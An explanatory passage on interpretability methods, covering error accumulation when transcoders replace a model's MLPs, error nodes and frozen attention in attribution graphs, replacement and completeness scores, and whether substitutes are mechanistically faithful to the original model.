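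A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is partly protected from this accumulation of errors. Its first-layer features read $x_1$, which is still correct, so they write the same outputs to later layers as they did in training. Only the features of later layers read an altered stream.

### Amplification and damping

A simple recurrence shows how much depends on the way each layer treats the error it inherits. Let $d_\ell$ be the length of the drift, the difference between the altered stream and the original one, after $\ell$ replaced layers. If each layer multiplies the existing drift by $g$ and adds a fresh error of length $e$, then

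$$d_{\ell+1} = g\,d_\ell + e, \qquad d_0 = 0, \qquad d_n = e\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{\,n-1}).$$

With $e = 1$, the drift grows as follows.

| Factor $g$ | Drift after 5 layers | Drift after 17 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (damping) | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 17 |
| 1.2 (amplification) | 7.4 | 106 |

If layers damp the errors they receive, the drift levels off at $e/(1-g)$, which is 5 here. If layers amplify those errors, the earliest ones eventually contribute the most to the drift because they pass through the most layers.

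Unfamiliar inputs raise the factor further. If the fresh error grows with the drift, from $e$ to $e + c\,d_\ell$, the recurrence keeps its form but $g$ becomes $g + c$. In a model that damps drift slightly, with $g = 0.95$ and $c = 0$, the drift after 17 layers is about $12e$. If $c$ is 0.1 instead, the factor becomes 1.05 and the drift more than doubles, to about $26e$.

Real errors are vectors, so the recurrence is only a rough guide. At $g = 1$, the drift reaches 17 only if all the errors point the same way. If they are perpendicular, as unrelated directions in a large space nearly are, the drift is $\sqrt{17}$, about 4. The stream also carries each error forward in full unless a later layer writes something that cancels part of it, so the absolute drift is hard to damp. But normalization rescales the stream before each attention part and MLP, so these respond to the drift relative to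 the stream's length. If the stream grows from layer to layer, the relative drift can shrink even when the absolute drift doesn't.

The prediction doesn't necessarily worsen at the same rate as the drift. If a model tolerates small errors but not large ones, as Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2 small, several errors that would each be harmless alone could together make the prediction worse.

### The 50% figure

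Ameisen and colleagues tested the uncorrected replacement model on their 18-layer research model. Its first layer has no MLP, so the CLT replaced 17 MLPs. They used their largest CLT for this model, which had 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

The prompts were a random sample of text similar to the model's training data. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" ones. The confidence limit lowers the figure because it removes the predictions that are hardest to overturn. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the difference between their logits must change by 2.9 before they swap places. At 0.40 and 0.35, a change of 0.13 is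 enough. Requiring a correct prediction probably raises the figure slightly, since correct predictions tend to be more confident than wrong ones.

Agreement on ordinary text would therefore be higher. For example, if the original model were over 80% confident at 40% of positions, and the replacement model matched it at 95% of those and 50% of the rest, overall agreement would be 68%. These shares are made up, and the real ones depend on the model and the text.

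Even so, 50% is far above chance for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. But half of the predictions that weren't obvious changed, even though the average layer reproduced nearly nine-tenths of the variance in its MLP's output. The result may not carry over to other models, since the largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly twice the reconstruction error, 21.7%.

Agreement rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders, probably in part because some of a CLT's output at each layer comes from features that read the stream earlier, before much error had built up. Ameisen and colleagues also compared both with a baseline that needs no training, which keeps the original neurons but sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Raising the threshold leaves fewer active neurons but increases the error. Both kinds of transcoder offered a much better trade-off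 between reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability than this baseline.

### Why 98.7% is not comparable

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of AI agents that store facts between conversations. They replaced the MLPs of four Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders, each with 163,840 features. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts for the 0.6B and 14B models, and on 97.3% for the 4B and 8B models.

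The prompts covered three tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from memory. Each prompt ended with the start of an answer in JSON, a structured text format, and the test covered only the next token. In the second task, the answer had to be one of four words: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Predictions in such a narrow setting are probably more confident than those that passed Ameisen and colleagues' filter. Each model received 50 prompts per task, or 150 in total, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches and 97.3% to 146.

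Mao and colleagues also don't specify whether they corrected the replacement model in the agreement test. For their circuits, they froze the attention patterns and normalization at their original values and added error terms, which restore what each transcoder misses. A model with all of these corrections should match the original on every prompt, apart from rounding differences.

The results suggest that the corrections were on. The mean KL divergence over the 100 highest logits was between 0.0004 and 0.0026 nats. Delisle and Tan's standard splices of a single SAE raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, at least 30 times as much. It would be surprising if replacing 28 to 40 MLPs without correction did so much less damage, even though Delisle and Tan used small SAEs and ordinary prose. Mao and colleagues also used sparser transcoders for the 0.6B and 14B models, and these scored no worse than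 the others, although sparser substitutes usually have larger errors. Neither observation is conclusive, because confident predictions would also lower KL and the scores differ by only two prompts.

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18-layer research model | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B |
| Substitute | One CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
| Attention patterns | Recomputed | Frozen for circuits, unspecified for the test |
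| Error terms | None | Used for circuits, unspecified for the test |
| Prompts | Varied text, original correct but under 80% confident | 150 memory-task prompts per model |
| Same top token | 50% | 97.3 to 98.7% |

Mao and colleagues found no circuit for extracting facts in the 0.6B model, and cited the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the test included error terms, even poor transcoders would have scored about as high, so the agreement couldn't rule them out.

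### Measuring inherited error with residualized SAEs

Researchers can measure how much of the damage comes from altered inputs by running the same substitutes on both original and altered inputs. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReSAE* with SAEs on the residual stream at several layers. In clean-input replacement, which they call teacher-forced, each SAE encodes the activation from a normal run of the original model. In sequential replacement, each SAE encodes the activation as changed by the earlier SAEs, as it would in a full replacement model.

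They proposed the method in order to test a new kind of SAE. Much of the stream at one layer is information carried forward from earlier layers, and ordinary SAEs learn it again at each layer. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the streams at two selected layers, a residualized SAE (ReSAE) at the second learns only the part that a linear prediction from the first misses:

$$r = s_2 - (A s_1 + c)$$

Linear regression fixes the matrix $A$ and the vector $c$ before SAE training begins. The method reconstructs $s_2$ by adding the SAE's reconstruction of $r$ to the prediction from the reconstructed $s_1$.

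This helps with altered inputs. If the first reconstruction is wrong by $\delta$, the original layers in between turn the error into a change of roughly $J\delta$ in $s_2$, where $J$ is their Jacobian. The ReSAE's input is then

$$(s_2 + J\delta) - \big(A(s_1 + \delta) + c\big) = r + (J - A)\,\delta .$$

If $A$ is close to $J$, most of the error cancels and the second SAE receives an input close to those it was trained on. The output still contains $A\delta$ because the method adds the prediction back. The method therefore reduces the recurrence's extra error term $c$, which comes from unfamiliar inputs, but doesn't remove the existing drift.

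Poduval and colleagues measured the increase in cross-entropy when they replaced the stream at four, five or seven layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active features per layer.

| | ReSAE, clean inputs | ReSAE, sequential | Ordinary SAE, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss (nats) | 0.026–0.058 | 0.743–1.093 | 1.591–2.371 |
| Perplexity relative to the original | 1.03–1.06 times | 2.1–3.0 times | 4.9–10.7 times |

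Altered inputs made the damage at least 12 times as large for the ReSAEs. Residualization roughly halved the increase in loss during sequential replacement, but the spliced model still predicted text far worse than the original.

With four layers of Pythia-1.4B replaced, ReSAEs explained 78 to 86% of the variance in the stream, while ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90%. With clean inputs, ReSAEs still had lower loss at every sparsity level. Their loss was 2.398 nats with 320 active features, compared with 2.260 for the original model. In sequential replacement, ordinary SAEs did better at the sparsest settings, and ReSAEs overtook them at 160 active features. Poduval and colleagues suggest that a very sparse code loses information about $r$ that the linear prediction can't recover.

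They interpret the lower loss as a sign that ReSAEs use their features to represent what later layers use. The loss may also be lower partly because a ReSAE's reconstruction draws on more features. An ordinary SAE has to describe the whole stream at its layer with its own $k$ active features, while a ReSAE also uses the features of every earlier selected layer, through the chain of predictions. Equal $k$ therefore doesn't give the two methods equal information about the later layers.

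Poduval and colleagues also compared the degradation from replacing all four Pythia layers together with the sum of the degradations from replacing each one alone. For ordinary SAEs, the joint degradation was well below the sum, especially at low $k$. This is consistent with errors accumulating, because an SAE on the residual stream overwrites everything before it. A later splice may therefore discard information that an earlier one has already discarded, and that loss counts only once. For ReSAEs with at least 80 active features, the joint degradation was much closer to the sum, so it is easier to predict from single splices.

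### Vision and image generation

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced MLPs in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions. CLIP's vision transformer splits the image into patches, gives each patch a token, and adds a summary token whose final vector determines the label. They replaced the MLPs in the last layers first, then extended the replacement towards the first layer. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for one 12-layer version, with the CLT first and per-layer transcoders second.

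| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| Last 2 | 61.2 / 61.5 | 43.1 / 43.0 | 80.6 / 80.7 |
| Last 5 | 62.1 / 61.1 | 43.1 / 43.0 | 80.4 / 80.0 |
| Last 9 | 54.8 / 56.2 | 41.3 / 41.1 | 75.4 / 76.5 |
| All 12 | 51.1 / 53.9 | 39.1 / 39.5 | 68.9 / 70.1 |

Reconstruction error doesn't explain this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the CLT explained at least 96% of the variance at the first layer and only about 86% around the eighth to tenth, yet replacing the last five layers did no harm. Errors in early layers pass through more of the network. Late errors in the patch tokens also have few chances to affect the label, because only the remaining attention layers can carry them to the summary token. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs for the summary token alone, accuracy stayed near the original even with all 12 layers replaced.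 But they didn't replace early layers alone, so the results don't fully separate the effect of depth from the effect of replacing more layers.

When every MLP was replaced, per-layer transcoders slightly outperformed the CLT on all three datasets, the reverse of Ameisen and colleagues' result. Whether CLTs do better in full replacement may therefore depend on the model or the training setup.

In image generators that work by denoising, errors can also build up from step to step, because the same network runs several times and each step starts from the previous step's output. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained 32 transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], which makes an image in four steps. The transcoders covered the separate image and text MLPs in the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks. With all 32 in place and no correction, the final internal representation of the image had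 an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original's over 512 prompts. The images kept their overall composition but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Mazur and colleagues also ran a version with error terms and frozen attention, which left only rounding errors. When they used it for the last step alone, the mean squared difference in the final representation was 0.00008. When they used it for the first step and the original model for the other three, it was 0.025, about 300 times as large.

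## Error terms and frozen components: matching the original by construction

Errors stop accumulating if a researcher corrects each transcoder's output before it reaches the next layer. Ameisen and colleagues do this in the *local replacement model*, which they build separately for each prompt. On that prompt, it reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly, whereas their uncorrected replacement model matched the original's most likely token only half the time. But the correction would produce an exact match with any transcoders, even useless ones, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoders are good.

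### Building the model for one prompt

The researcher starts by running the original model on the prompt. This run supplies the attention patterns, the factors by which normalization rescales the stream, and the error of each transcoder. The *error term* for layer $\ell$ is

$$E_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) - \mathrm{TC}_\ell(x_\ell).$$

This vector has the opposite sign to the error $\varepsilon$ in the previous section because it is the correction to the transcoder's output. There is one such vector for every layer and token position. With a CLT, $\mathrm{TC}_\ell(x_\ell)$ stands for everything that the features of layer $\ell$ and earlier layers write to layer $\ell$.

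The researcher then runs the transcoders in place of the MLPs and adds the error terms as constants. In the two-layer model, the first transcoder receives the original $x_1$, so $\mathrm{TC}_1(x_1) + E_1$ equals $y_1$. The second attention part therefore receives the original stream. This means the second transcoder receives the original $x_2$, and $\mathrm{TC}_2(x_2) + E_2$ equals $y_2$. The same reasoning applies to any number of layers.

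Error terms are enough to produce the match, since attention would compute its original patterns anyway if it read the original stream. *Freezing* the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values has a different purpose. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, it removes the nonlinearities that remain outside the transcoders. The input to feature $j$ of the second transcoder then splits into an exact sum:

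$$r_j \cdot x_2 = r_j \cdot e + r_j \cdot h_1 + \sum_i z_i\,(r_j \cdot w_i) + r_j \cdot E_1 + r_j \cdot h_2$$

Dunefsky and colleagues' version was approximate, but this one is exact because $E_1$ adds whatever the first transcoder missed. With frozen patterns, the attention outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ also split into contributions from embeddings, features and error terms.

Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from one feature to another is the earlier feature's activation times the weight connecting them on that prompt, including any routes through attention heads. Error terms appear as *error nodes*, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones because they are constants.

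One of their graphs is for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote that word's first letter, and from those to features that promote the whole of "DAG".

### Error nodes in earlier work on SAEs

Ameisen and colleagues adopted error nodes from earlier work on SAEs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, and treated both the features and the error as parts of the model's computation. The errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance. By keeping them, Marks and colleagues could study the intact model and still separate what the features explained from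 what they didn't.

They looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. To estimate how much a node matters, they approximated how the output would change if the node took its value from a contrasting prompt, such as one with "teachers" instead of "teacher". They then tested each circuit by setting every node outside it to that node's average value. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half.

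Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't fair, because a neuron is one number and an error node is a whole vector. They repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors on the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. The small circuits thus depended heavily on error nodes, which nobody could interpret. They also noticed that with better SAEs, a smaller share of the total effect passed through error nodes, and they suggested using that share to measure SAE quality.

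### Why exact agreement is no evidence

Suppose a layer computes $x^2$, the substitute computes $3x$, and the researcher builds the local replacement model at $x = 2$. The original output is 4 and the substitute's is 6, so the error term is −2. A substitute that always outputs 0 would need an error term of 4.

| Input | Original, $x^2$ | Corrected $3x$ | Corrected 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
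| 2.1 | 4.41 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Both substitutes match the original exactly at $x = 2$ and nowhere else in the table. If every transcoder in a language model always output zero, the local replacement model would still reproduce the original logits on its prompt. Its graph would have no features, and error nodes would supply every MLP's contribution.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. The comparison is a little generous, because an error term corrects only the value at that point, while a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the slope. For $x^2$ at 2, the Taylor approximation is $4 + 4(x-2)$, which has the correct slope of 4, but the corrected substitutes have slopes of 3 and 0. This matters for attribution graphs because their edges depend on the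 slopes.

### Measuring how much the features explain

Since the output always matches, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on it comes from features and how much from errors. They replace each edge weight by its absolute value, then scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of each node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

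The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and $B$ adds up the strengths of all paths between two nodes. If the graph has several output logits, their probabilities serve as weights.

Every path traced back from the logit through the graph ends at an embedding or an error node, because only these have no inputs. The *replacement score* is the share of the logit's input that traces back to embeddings rather than error nodes. The *completeness score* is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or embeddings, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output.

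In a graph with one embedding, one feature and one logit, suppose the logit takes 0.7 of its input from the feature and 0.3 from an error node, and the feature takes 0.8 of its input from the embedding and 0.2 from another error node. The only path from the embedding to the logit has strength 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is the replacement score. The errors account for the other 0.44, of which 0.3 reaches the logit directly and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 passes through the feature. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors. The logit has a share of 0.7 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 0.7, so the score is (0.7 + 0.56)/1.7, or about 0.74.

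Ameisen and colleagues scored example graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". Each substitute had 10 million features.

| Substitute | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the CLT's replacement score is much higher, probably because its paths are shorter. Replacement multiplies the non-error shares along a path, so a 10% error at each node leaves 81% after two steps and 53% after six, while completeness stays at 90%. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. As a rough check, $0.80^{2.3}$ is 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table. The CLT also scored better on average over a set of 260 prompts, and switching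 to it from per-layer transcoders helped more than adding features. However, shorter paths raise the replacement score whether or not the original model takes the same shortcuts.

Because the scores use absolute values, they don't show when influences cancel. If a feature receives +5 from other features and −4 from an error node, 56% of its input counts as explained, but without the error its input would be five times as large. The scores are also hard to compare across models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, even though its CLTs explained less of the variance in MLP outputs (70 to 80%) than the CLT that scored 0.61 on the telephone prompt.

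Despite its name, the "replacement score" doesn't measure what happens when transcoders replace the MLPs without correction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes it with FVU as a measure of reconstruction, and uses KL divergence and top-1 agreement to judge the replacement model as a whole. In that paper's tests, transcoders had FVU in the same range as substitutes built from the model's own neurons, but substantially higher KL divergence.

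A single score also doesn't show where in the model the errors are. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports FVU by layer for a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, with 10 active features in each layer. FVU was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. Graphs for this model would probably rely most on error terms in the middle of the network, where features tend to be more abstract. Letting the number of active features vary by layer raised both graph scores but lowered FVU in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

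### What pruning costs

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by ranking nodes by their influence on the logits and keeping the top nodes that account for about 80% of the total. They then rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep those that account for about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable.

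When they score a pruned graph, the nodes they removed count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the cost was as follows.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning can also remove error nodes. In the small graph above, the influences are 0.7 for the feature, 0.56 for the embedding, and 0.3 and 0.14 for the errors. The feature and the embedding make up 74% of the total, and adding the larger error would bring it to 92%. A threshold of 80% therefore removes both errors and leaves only the path from embedding to feature to logit, even though 44% of the logit's input came from errors. A reader needs to see the score alongside the graph to notice this.

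The paper's diagrams are simpler still because Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand and leave out ones that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognize a prompt as a maths problem. They deliberately didn't score these diagrams.

### What error nodes hide

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused. The local replacement model would have reproduced this refusal exactly, but its graph was useless for tracing how the model had recognized the request as harmful. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the words of the request were error nodes, which have no inputs. The errors were probably large because the text was unlike most of the CLT's training data.

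An error vector could contain many different concepts, and researchers don't yet have a good way to identify them. The preliminary project *What is the functional role of SAE errors* trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on SAE errors, but the results were inconclusive.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher may need to know why a "can't answer" feature stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, but the graph method doesn't find them by itself.

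### What frozen attention hides

Freezing the attention patterns also means that the graph, like Dunefsky and colleagues' circuits, can't show why a head attended where it did. In the acronym graph, for example, the word "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing the attention patterns, an effect the graph doesn't include.

Sometimes the choice of token is the main thing to explain. One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it picked that token.

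A multiple-choice question has the same problem. The question is when the Second World War ended, and the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, the answer "B" comes from features on the tokens around option B, but nothing shows how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph can omit this and still have a good replacement score, because the scores take the frozen patterns as given.

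### Bringing attention into the graph

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to explain some of these choices. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions from the stream at the current token, $x_q$, and at the token it might attend to, $x_k$. These are the query and key sides. Softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern. If SAEs write each stream as a sum of features, the score splits into terms for pairs of features:

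$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{q} z_j^{k}\,\big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the writing directions of the features, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for the head. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions* and rank them by size to find the feature pairs that contribute most to the head's attention. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

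On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features only on the key side, which these heads used to select a token to attend to. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. On the multiple-choice prompt, the heads attended to tokens with active "correct answer" features, more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. But Kamath and colleagues could not determine how the model computed those features, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

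For the calculation, Kamath and colleagues needed a different kind of substitute, with features after every attention layer to break up the routes between transcoder features. Information can pass between two transcoder features several layers apart through many sequences of attention heads. With 16 heads per layer and the option of skipping attention, there are $17^5$, or about 1.4 million, routes through five layers.

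Kamath and colleagues tried both SAEs on attention outputs and *multitoken transcoders*, which replace attention layers. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes these transcoders, in which each feature uses its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. With both methods, errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs. The team therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. This reduced the errors but made the edges through MLPs nonlinear again, the problem that transcoders had solved.

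QK attributions also explain only the attention scores, not the final attention pattern. A head may attend to a token because that token's score is high or because other tokens' scores are low. The method gives the scores at every position, but a researcher has to look for the important negative ones by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers another way to explain high scores by finding interpretable subspaces in which queries and keys match.

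The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces attention as well as the MLPs, and calls the result Complete Replacement Model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts a version for Qwen3-1.7B and describes it in *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. This version's graphs include sparse attention features as nodes and list the query and key features that made each one attend where it did. "Complete" means that the substitute covers both types of layer, not that it matches the original without error terms. Neuronpedia gives no figures for the size of the errors.

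Another approach is to change the original model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2 attend to fewer tokens. The retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of an edge in the attribution graph. However, the resulting circuits describe the retrained model, and ordinary GPT-2 may work differently. Frozen attention is still common, and Draye and colleagues list attention attribution as future work for their library.

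### Why steering experiments keep the error term

In a steering experiment, a researcher changes a feature's activation and observes the effect on the model. If the researcher splices in the substitute's output without its error term, the model's prediction may change before any steering.

At $x = 2$, the substitute $3x$ outputs 6, while the original outputs 4. If the 6 comes from one feature, halving that feature's activation lowers the substitute's output to 3. Compared with the original output of 4, this looks like a drop of 1, although the feature's contribution fell by 3. The researcher could compare it with the unsteered 6 instead, but then the later layers would start from a value that the original model never produced. With the error term of −2, the output starts at 4, as in the original, and falls to 1, a drop of 3 that matches the change in the feature's contribution.

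For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues keep the error terms when they compare how the local replacement model and the original respond to perturbations. A perturbation of size zero then has no effect on either. Marks and colleagues also left all the SAE errors in place in one test, and found that removing a few features eliminated the model's performance on subject–verb agreement. Since the errors were still there, poor reconstruction couldn't have caused the loss.

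The error term is accurate only for the run it was computed on. If steering at an earlier layer changes the input from 2 to 3, the original layer outputs 9. The substitute $3x$ would also output 9 on its own, but adding the old error term of −2 lowers its output to 7.

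## Same output, different mechanism

Adding an error term makes any transcoder match the original model's output on one prompt. A very accurate transcoder would hardly need the error term, but it might still compute its outputs by different steps. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is how closely a substitute follows the original model's computational steps.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, compares the problem to sorting, since many algorithms produce the same sorted list in different ways. Selection sort finds the smallest number not yet placed and swaps it into the next position. Insertion sort goes from left to right and moves each number back to its place among those already sorted. The two algorithms sort the list 2, 3, 1 as follows.

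| Procedure | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Insertion sort | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

The final results are the same for every list, so they can't show which procedure a computer used.

### Three properties that don't guarantee faithfulness

A substitute can have low reconstruction error and still be unfaithful. Suppose a layer copies its first input, and its first two inputs are always equal in the training text. A transcoder that copies the second input has no error on that text, but it will be wrong whenever the two inputs differ.

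Matching the original model's outputs doesn't show that a substitute works the same way either. Suppose the original adds 2 to a number in one layer and doubles the result in the next, while the substitute doubles the number first and then adds 4. Their outputs agree for every number. Starting from 3, both end at 10, but the original goes through 5 and the substitute through 6.

Features can also be easy to interpret without being faithful. If a layer adds numbers digit by digit, its replacement could instead use a lookup table, with one feature for each pair of numbers. The feature for 7 and 5 would output 12 and be easy to label correctly, but the original layer contains no such table.

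Olah also distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. If a model represents something as a continuous range, a transcoder may approximate it accurately with many separate features. That makes the model harder to understand, but what a researcher learns from the transcoder can still be true. An unfaithful transcoder, by contrast, can lead the researcher to false conclusions.

The risk of reproducing a layer's output through a different mechanism is greater with transcoders than with SAEs. If an SAE's features are interpretable and reproduce the activation vector, they are a valid description of it, but a transcoder with equally good features can still compute the layer's output differently from the way the layer does. Olah writes that he underestimated how radical the move from SAEs to transcoders was.

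### Why training can produce a different mechanism

We might expect substitutes to be unfaithful because a network can usually compute the same function in several ways, especially if it only has to be right on limited data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that even a single trained network can fit several incompatible explanations. They trained MLPs on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation.

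In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found many subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. There were several valid ways to interpret each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted, and both passed perfectly. The networks were tiny and the study didn't involve transcoders, but it shows that strict tests can fail to single out one mechanism.

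A transcoder's training loss contains only a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, neither of which depends on the steps inside the original layer. If two sets of features reconstruct the output equally well, the set with fewer active features has the lower loss. The original model was trained to predict text without a sparsity penalty, so it may not use the sparsest accurate solution. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a fundamentally different function, which could produce large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

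This argument shows that unfaithful substitutes are possible, but not that they are common. If the original model computes with a few active features at a time, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, those features may also be the sparsest accurate solution. Sparsity would then help training find the original model's mechanism.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the more general philosophical point that a behavioural test can only distinguish mechanisms that behave differently in that test. They compare a transcoder to a model organism in biology, a species that scientists study in place of another on the assumption that the two are similar. They say that a CLT counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's. This criterion is closer to output fidelity, since Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by how similarly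 the two models respond to perturbations. Šekrst and Geld accept that experiments on the original model reduce the problem, but argue that some of it remains because the features researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder.

### How far matching every layer helps

Olah answers part of this worry. Transcoders have to predict the output of every layer, not just the final prediction, and each prediction passes through only one nonlinearity. This leaves much less room for a different mechanism. Two sorting programs that must have the same numbers in memory after every step probably use the same algorithm. In the adding and doubling example, the substitute would fail after the first layer because it outputs 6 instead of 5.

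The match only has to hold on the training data, so a different mechanism can still meet the requirement. On the list 3, 1, 2, selection sort and insertion sort both go through 1, 3, 2 and end at 1, 2, 3. If every training example were like this, even comparing memory after each step would not distinguish the two algorithms. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text makes such coincidences rare, but they don't claim this guarantees faithfulness.

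A transcoder can also match a layer's output while computing it differently than the layer does. The transcoder that copied the wrong input would match the output at every token of its training text. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features from an early layer can write directly to a later layer's output, so the CLT can match every layer while skipping steps that the original model takes.

### A transcoder that memorizes a repeated input

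Olah built a toy model to show that a transcoder can diverge from the original within a single layer. The original layer replaces each number in its input with its absolute value, using two ReLU neurons per number:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each $x_i$ in the training data is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on this data with the tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used, the transcoder learns features that almost exactly match the original's neurons. If the penalty is the plain sum of activations, the transcoder tends to learn duplicate features.

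Olah then replaced 5% of the training inputs with the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned a new feature that responds to this point and writes a copy of it:

$$\text{contribution to } y = p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(a\,p \cdot x - b)$$

Olah calls this a *datapoint feature*. If $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature's activation at $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, and it writes $(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, the correct output. Its activation at $(1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$ is zero. The transcoder has memorized $p$, although the original layer treats $p$ like any other input. If the original layer had also memorized $p$, the same feature would be faithful.

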